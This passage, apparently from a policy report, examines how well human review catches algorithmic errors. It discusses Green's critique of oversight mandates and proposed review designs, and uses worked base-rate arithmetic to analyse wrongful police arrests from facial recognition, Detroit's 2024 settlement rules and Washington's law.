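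People who approve 93 percent of requests may still be reviewing them carefully, since most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and its user refuses 70. A careful user could catch all 10, while one who refused 70 at random would catch fewer than one on average. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so a company would need to know which requests were harmful to tell whether its users were careful.

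### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions that are "solely" automated.

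Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what human review policies ask of them. One argument against these policies is that they nevertheless make it acceptable for a government to use a faulty algorithm, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. On this view, officials and vendors get a false sense of security and can blame the employee who signed the decision when something goes wrong.

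Green would replace this with "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they could do the job and that the algorithm improved their decisions. The agency would then publish its case and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

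For example, a welfare agency might want a program that flags people for benefit fraud, with staff checking every flag. The agency could argue that these checks take the program outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. Under Green's proposal, it would have to show that the staff can tell false flags from true ones. If they confirmed nearly all of the false flags in a trial, the agency could not use their checks to justify the program.

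The point about legitimacy is strong. In California, a business can avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person review each one, and nobody has to measure whether that person catches any errors. But the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. The hotline staff responded to faulty scores, and a minority of judges improved on the algorithm. These are exceptions, but an agency could try to learn from them.

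Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) partly agree with Green. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, they also want agencies to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate, and to avoid it if not. But they would require human oversight of the systems agencies do use, by people with enough time for the work and real power to change or suspend a system. They also want benefit recipients to have a say in whether and how agencies adopt a system.

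They acknowledge that existing research doesn't show which kinds of oversight work for public benefits. Elsewhere in the report, they say that human oversight improves outcomes and cite Green's paper, which argues nearly the opposite. Their experience of challenging benefit cuts therefore supports their case for keeping reviewers better than the research they cite does.

Public approval could also become a formality. An agency might pick the most favorable study of its reviewers, and few residents have time to read a technical report about welfare software. Washington's facial recognition law already requires a public report and community meetings, though not public approval. Green's proposal is stricter because the agency would have to wait for approval, but its value would depend on who decides and how closely they examine the evidence.

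Approval and individual review also solve different problems. An approval process can stop an agency from buying a program that treats poor people unfairly, but it can't find a stranger's debt in one applicant's file three years later. Green proposes that we stop treating human review as sufficient, not that we abolish it.

### Designs that might improve review

To improve review, an employer needs to raise *d* without raising *f* too much. Telling people to be more sceptical may raise both. Some changes to how people work look more promising, but researchers have tested few of them on consequential decisions.

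One option is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced over-reliance on the AI when it was wrong, compared with showing its suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most, so an employer who relied on a staff survey might drop the most effective one. Judging first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task herself.

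Once there are two separate judgments, an employer can have another expert examine only the disagreements. Comparing the unaided readings with the AI's answers in the lung pathology trial gives a rough estimate of how this would work. Only one of the two was right in about 831 readings, the AI in 797 and the pathologist in 34. Both were wrong in another 86 readings, and a disagreement check would miss nearly all of those.

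Alternatively, the hospital could ask pathologists to review only the cases where the AI was least confident. All 15 of the AI's mistakes were in the third of cases where its confidence was lowest. The pathologists had not seen these confidence figures. The table compares the options.

| Arrangement | Error rate in the lung pathology trial |
|---|---|
| Pathologists work alone | 16.8% |
| Pathologists review every case with the AI | 8.3% |
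| Pathologists review only the AI's least confident third | About 4.8% (calculated) |
| An expert settles disagreements and is right 90% of the time | About 3.2% (calculated) |
| The hospital accepts every AI diagnosis | 2.3% |

The calculated rows are estimates from data that Guo and colleagues collected for another purpose, and the trial did not test either arrangement. The assumption of 90 percent is generous because these would be some of the hardest cases. At 80 percent, the disagreement check would have an error rate of about 4.8 percent. Both arrangements would still do better than review of every case, mainly because they would give pathologists fewer chances to reject a correct diagnosis.

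If a bank reviewed only the cases where the machine's confidence score was low, it would miss mistakes in the cases with high scores. The bank would also need to review a random sample of the other cases, and any case where an applicant disputes the facts.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people decide only whether an output is wrong and another group work out the right answer. The first group would have no reason to accept a doubtful output just to avoid the work of correcting it. At a bank, an officer could flag a suspicious refusal with one click instead of writing a page to justify an approval. Beck and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and easier flagging might produce more false alarms.

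Planted errors, which can help in training, also let an employer measure *d* during ordinary work. The bank would need many of them. If officers catch 50 of 100, their true rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent. To measure *f*, the bank would also have to include files where it knows the program is right. The planted errors should resemble the program's real ones. If they are typing mistakes, for example, the officers will just become good at finding typing mistakes.

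Reviewers could also learn more from what happens after their decisions. A loan officer who overrides a refusal will eventually find out if the borrower defaults, but one who confirms a wrongful refusal never finds out that it was wrong. She may conclude that confirming refusals is safer than overriding them. A bank could partly correct this by approving a small random sample of applicants just under its cut-off and telling officers how many repaid. It would lose money on some of these loans, but it would learn whether its refusals are right.

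A short test may give the wrong answer, whatever design an employer chooses, because people change as they get used to a machine. Reviewers might trust it more each month, start to ignore its warnings, or slowly learn when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people decide and found that only 51 dealt with this problem.

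Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of seeing a machine's advice for the first time from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose a program raises loan officers' accuracy by 4 percentage points in their first week, but getting used to it lowers their accuracy by 6 points over the following year. The long-run effect is a 2-point drop, although a one-week trial would have shown only the initial gain.

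They propose measuring both effects with a trial in which some staff get the advice throughout, others never get it, and the rest start or stop getting it on different dates. The bank could then compare officers who had used the scores for a year with colleagues seeing them for the first time that week. It could also check whether officers who had just lost the scores could still judge an application without them.

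## What happened when police facial recognition came under these rules?

Police forces that promised to treat a face match only as a lead have still arrested the wrong people. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knows of at least 15 such cases in the United States. Detroit, where three happened, adopted much stricter rules in 2024, and its police then cut their searches by about 90%. Microsoft first proposed its safeguards for facial recognition, so these cases show how the four requirements work together in their original setting.

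### Why most matches can be wrong

A detective often has a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera. Facial recognition software compares it with every photo in a gallery, which might hold arrest or driving licence photos, and returns the faces that look most similar.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gallery holds a million people and that the software wrongly matches one innocent face in a million. Each search then produces one false match on average. Suppose also that the culprit has a photo in the gallery 30 percent of the time, and that the software finds it in 95 percent of those cases. It therefore finds the right person in 28.5 percent of searches. In 1,000 searches:

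- Correct matches: 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 285
- False matches: 1,000 × 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000
- Share of matches that are correct: 285 / (285 + 1,000) = about 22%

Nearly four in five matches point to an innocent person, even though the software correctly rejects 999,999 of every million innocent faces. Each search includes a million innocent faces and at most one correct match, so false matches outnumber correct ones.

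If the software never missed a culprit whose photo was in the gallery, the share of matches that are correct would rise only slightly, to 23 percent. Cutting the false-match rate to a tenth would raise the share to 74 percent. Making the gallery ten times larger would lower it to about 9 percent, even if the gallery contained every culprit.

Real searches can be worse than this, because a blurry or badly lit picture makes errors more likely. NIST found that false-match rates also differ widely between groups, so a match can be much less reliable for some suspects than for others.

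### Why a lookalike fools the person who checks

An officer who compares the two photos will catch some false matches. But the software picks out the innocent people who look most like the culprit, so their faces are unusually hard to tell apart from the culprit's, and short courses in comparing faces do not seem to make people better at it.

An eyewitness also has difficulty telling a lookalike from the culprit. In a photo line-up, police usually show the suspect among several "fillers", people they know to be innocent. If facial recognition software chose the suspect because he resembles the culprit, and an officer chose the fillers from a general description, the suspect will often look the most like the culprit even if he is innocent. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this "a rigged lineup".

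Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 80 percent of the time when he is in the line-up, and pick an innocent lookalike 50 percent of the time. Of the 1,285 people matched in the example, they would identify 228 culprits and 500 innocent people. Only 31 percent of the people identified would be guilty, compared with 22 percent of those matched, although each case would now seem to rest on two separate pieces of evidence. If police had not chosen suspects for their looks, and witnesses therefore picked innocent ones only 10 percent of the time, about 70 percent of the people identified would be guilty.

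### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, after facial recognition software wrongly identified him as the man who stole watches from a Shinola store in 2018. They held him for 30 hours. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States. The table follows the account in *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the ACLU, which represented him.

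| Step | What police did | What was absent or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Search | They sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, who searched a gallery. | Testing: accuracy figures from clear photos say little about a picture this poor. |
| Match | They received a possible match with Williams's expired driving licence photo. | Notice and consent: he had posed for a licence, and no city policy required anyone to tell him about the match. |
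| Line-up | They showed his photo to a security contractor who had not been in the store and had only watched the video. | Review: the contractor compared the same poor footage with a face chosen to resemble it. |
| Warrant | A detective asked a magistrate for an arrest warrant but left out facts that cast doubt on the match and the line-up. | Review: the magistrate had the authority to refuse but not the information. |
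| Throughout | Officers worked without a policy on facial recognition. | Training: the lawsuit alleged that the city had not taught them the dangers. |

Besides the detective, the contractor and the magistrate could have stopped the arrest, but neither was in a position to find the error. The contractor had no memory of the thief to compare with the photo, and the magistrate did not know this. Williams was nowhere near the store during the theft, but that could help him only if somebody checked where he had been.

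The city later agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported.

### Rules that police did not follow

Detroit's civilian police board approved its first facial recognition policy in 2019. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news site, the policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required a supervisor to approve each match, and barred arrests based only on a match. But in February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match.

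The word "only" weakened the rule. In each of the city's known cases, police put the matched person's picture in a line-up and a witness picked it. Police could then argue that they had more than a match, even though the line-up mostly repeated the software's result.

Other forces have made the same mistakes. In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. Facial recognition had matched him to a grainy picture, and a restaurant employee had picked him from a line-up. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that the police did not tell the court that an employee had described the culprit as a "regular", or that number-plate cameras had not recorded Dillon's car nearby. He pledged the title to his truck for bail before prosecutors dropped the case.

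Some police have allegedly made arrests without even holding a line-up. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail alleges that North Dakota police had no evidence against her except a facial recognition match (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). McConvey (2026) also reports, in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, that police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated lists of possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest. The city's sheriff had said that a match was not enough, according to News From The States.

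Warnings therefore seem to do little by themselves. ACLU of Maryland lawyers wrote that in most known cases, police had been warned not to rely on a match alone but arrested an innocent person anyway. The ACLU chooses which cases to publicise and sues over many of them, but the pattern fits what happened in Detroit.

Courts may give the warnings more force. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's wrongful-arrest suit proceed against a detective who had allegedly relied only on a match. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective's department already had a policy against this. The ruling is an early one, and it might not have helped Williams or Dillon, because police had line-ups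 in both cases.

Whether the police department in Reno, Nevada, is liable for a wrongful arrest may depend on what it taught its officers, according to Burt (2026) in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

### How many people have police wrongly arrested?

The ACLU's figure of 15 dates from June 2026 and covers ten states. Kentucky isn't one of them, so Osorio's case would bring the total to at least 16. The true number is probably higher, because people who never learn that police used the software can't report it, and an innocent person who pleads guilty may never be cleared.

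The Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in New York City in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Police held one of its clients, Trevis Williams, for two days. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and they were looking for a man of 5 feet 6 inches. An officer could have noticed that difference without any skill in comparing faces.

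In November 2026, New York City's Department of Investigation found that the city's police largely complied with a law requiring them to publish their surveillance policies, but had gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping. A department can meet its duty of public notice while its other safeguards are weak. The Legal Aid Society (2025) had alleged that officers searched photos outside the gallery their own policy allowed. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that about 8,700 of 26,000 searches skipped a supervisor's check. That figure needs caution because it comes from the blog of a company that sells face-comparison software.

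None of these counts gives an error rate. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many arrests followed a match and how many of the people arrested were innocent.

### Detroit's rules since 2024

Williams's lawsuit ended in June 2024 with a settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). It controls each step from the search to the arrest:

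- **Search.** Police may search only still images, and only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. An examiner must reject a picture that is too poor.
- **Match.** A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the first examiner.
- **Line-up.** A supervisor must first confirm that reliable evidence other than the match links the suspect to the crime. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect.
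- **Arrest.** A match and a line-up together are not enough. Police need further independent evidence, and two commanding officers must approve.
- **Disclosure.** If prosecutors bring charges, they must receive the records of the search, which can then reach the defence.

These rules would have blocked Williams's arrest for several reasons. Shoplifting isn't on the list of crimes, the still was blurry, the contractor had not seen the thief in person, and there was no independent evidence.

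Examiners must also record how many other photos of the matched person were in the gallery. If it held six pictures of him and the software picked only one old licence photo, that is a reason to doubt the match. The form carries a warning that any match is false if the culprit has no photo in the gallery. Most of the false matches in the worked example happen for this reason.

Detectives must learn these rules and how the technology fails, including its lower accuracy on people with darker skin. The settlement doesn't require them to pass a test, but a detective who breaks the facial recognition policy can lose her job, which gives her a stronger reason to follow it than a warning printed on a form does.

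The demand for independent evidence is probably the most important change, though it isn't one of the four requirements. It gives reviewers something to check that doesn't depend on the suspect's face. Suppose phone records place 60 percent of culprits near the scene but only 1 percent of innocent lookalikes. Of the 1,285 people matched in the example, the records would place 171 culprits and 10 innocent people near the scene, so about 94 percent of them would be guilty. Three examiners who study the same two faces can't achieve this, because the same resemblance may fool them all.

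The drawback is that police would not get this evidence against the other 114 culprits. The settlement also allows weak evidence. Its examples include DNA and phone data, but also eyewitness testimony, which can be vague or mistaken. The court's power to enforce the settlement and the ban on weakening the rules both end in June 2028.

### What happened in Detroit afterwards

Detroit's police ran about 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to figures the department gave BridgeDetroit. The department attributed the drop to the new rules. The share that produced a possible match also fell, from 60 percent of 115 requests in 2020 to one of nine searches in 2025. At the 2020 rate, the chance of getting so few matches in nine searches would be less than 1 in 200. Examiners have therefore probably become stricter, unless the pictures have become worse.

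The rules clearly changed what police did, but it is harder to tell whether they prevented wrongful arrests. BridgeDetroit's April 2026 article lists none in the city since Woodruff's, though there had been only three in about seven years. At that rate, the probability of two years without one would be about 42 percent even if nothing had changed. Still, a department that makes nine searches a year has far fewer chances to arrest a lookalike than one that makes 100.

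Much of this is the Detroit Police Department's own account. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists no searches that violated policy in 2025. BridgeDetroit asked the state police how often they had run searches for Detroit and received a bill for $1,000. The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition matches since 2017. The department has finished the audit but did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

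### What is known about Washington's law

There is much less evidence about how agencies in Washington State have followed its 2020 law. At least one agency has taken the first step, since the state's technology office published a notice of intent in 2023. But agencies file these notices with their own city councils, port commissions or other governing bodies. Measuring compliance would mean collecting the documents from all of them and finding any agencies that use the technology without filing.

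Some agencies do not have to file. The Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020) lists exemptions for the state's Department of Licensing and for systems that federal rules require. Legislators had planned a task force to study facial recognition, but the governor vetoed it for lack of money.

In Washington, agencies and judges must report each year on warrants for facial recognition surveillance. Those reports won't reveal much about cases like Williams's, because police there don't need a warrant to try to identify a face in an old still image.

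The law might not have prevented Williams's arrest either. It forbids police to use a match as the "sole basis" for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, but the line-up in his case was arguably a second basis. A trained detective with authority to drop the case could have served as the human reviewer. The law also gives police until trial to tell defendants about the software, so they could have told Williams after he had spent 30 hours in a cell.

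### Strict rules or a ban?

Some opponents think no set of rules is enough. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police use is too dangerous whether or not the technology is fully accurate. A system that made no mistakes could still identify everyone at a protest. Better testing and review can't address that objection, because the harm comes from correct matches.

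The ACLU calls Detroit's rules the best in the nation, but its lawyer Ramis Wadood told BridgeDetroit that the number of facial recognition searches "should be zero". According to Dillon's lawsuit, at least 20 jurisdictions have banned the technology, including San Francisco and Vermont.

Police reply that a ban would leave crimes unsolved. The Michigan State Police warn that examiners would have to compare pictures by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive and putting the public at greater risk. The Security Industry Association, which represents vendors, points to uses that Washington's law allows, such as finding missing children and identifying the dead. A false match in those cases may waste time or distress a family, but it is less likely to put anyone in jail.

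The claim about solved crimes is plausible, since even in the worked example the software finds 285 culprits in 1,000 searches. But Detroit spent about $2.4 million on the technology and has no figures on how often it led to an arrest or a conviction. Researchers could look for an increase in unsolved crimes after 2023, but 100 searches a year are probably too few to affect citywide figures. They would learn more by checking which leads from 2020 helped to convict someone police would not otherwise have found.

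A city's ban can also fail to prevent searches if its officers may ask another agency to run them. In Dillon's case, one police department made the arrest, a second agency ran the search, and a third operated the system. Detroit's rules cover requests to and from outside agencies, but they don't bind other Michigan police forces that use the state's system.

People also disagree about the influence of Microsoft, which sold facial recognition and employed the sponsor of Washington's law. The ACLU of Washington would have preferred a moratorium to that law. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had praised Microsoft's 2018 proposals on testing and human review but objected that the company wanted limits on police tracking people in public and did not address police identifying someone from a single picture.

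A company's commercial interest doesn't make its proposals wrong, and a moratorium would also have stopped searches for missing people. But Public Knowledge's objection has held up well. Police identified Williams and Dillon from single pictures, and Washington's law allows such searches without a warrant.
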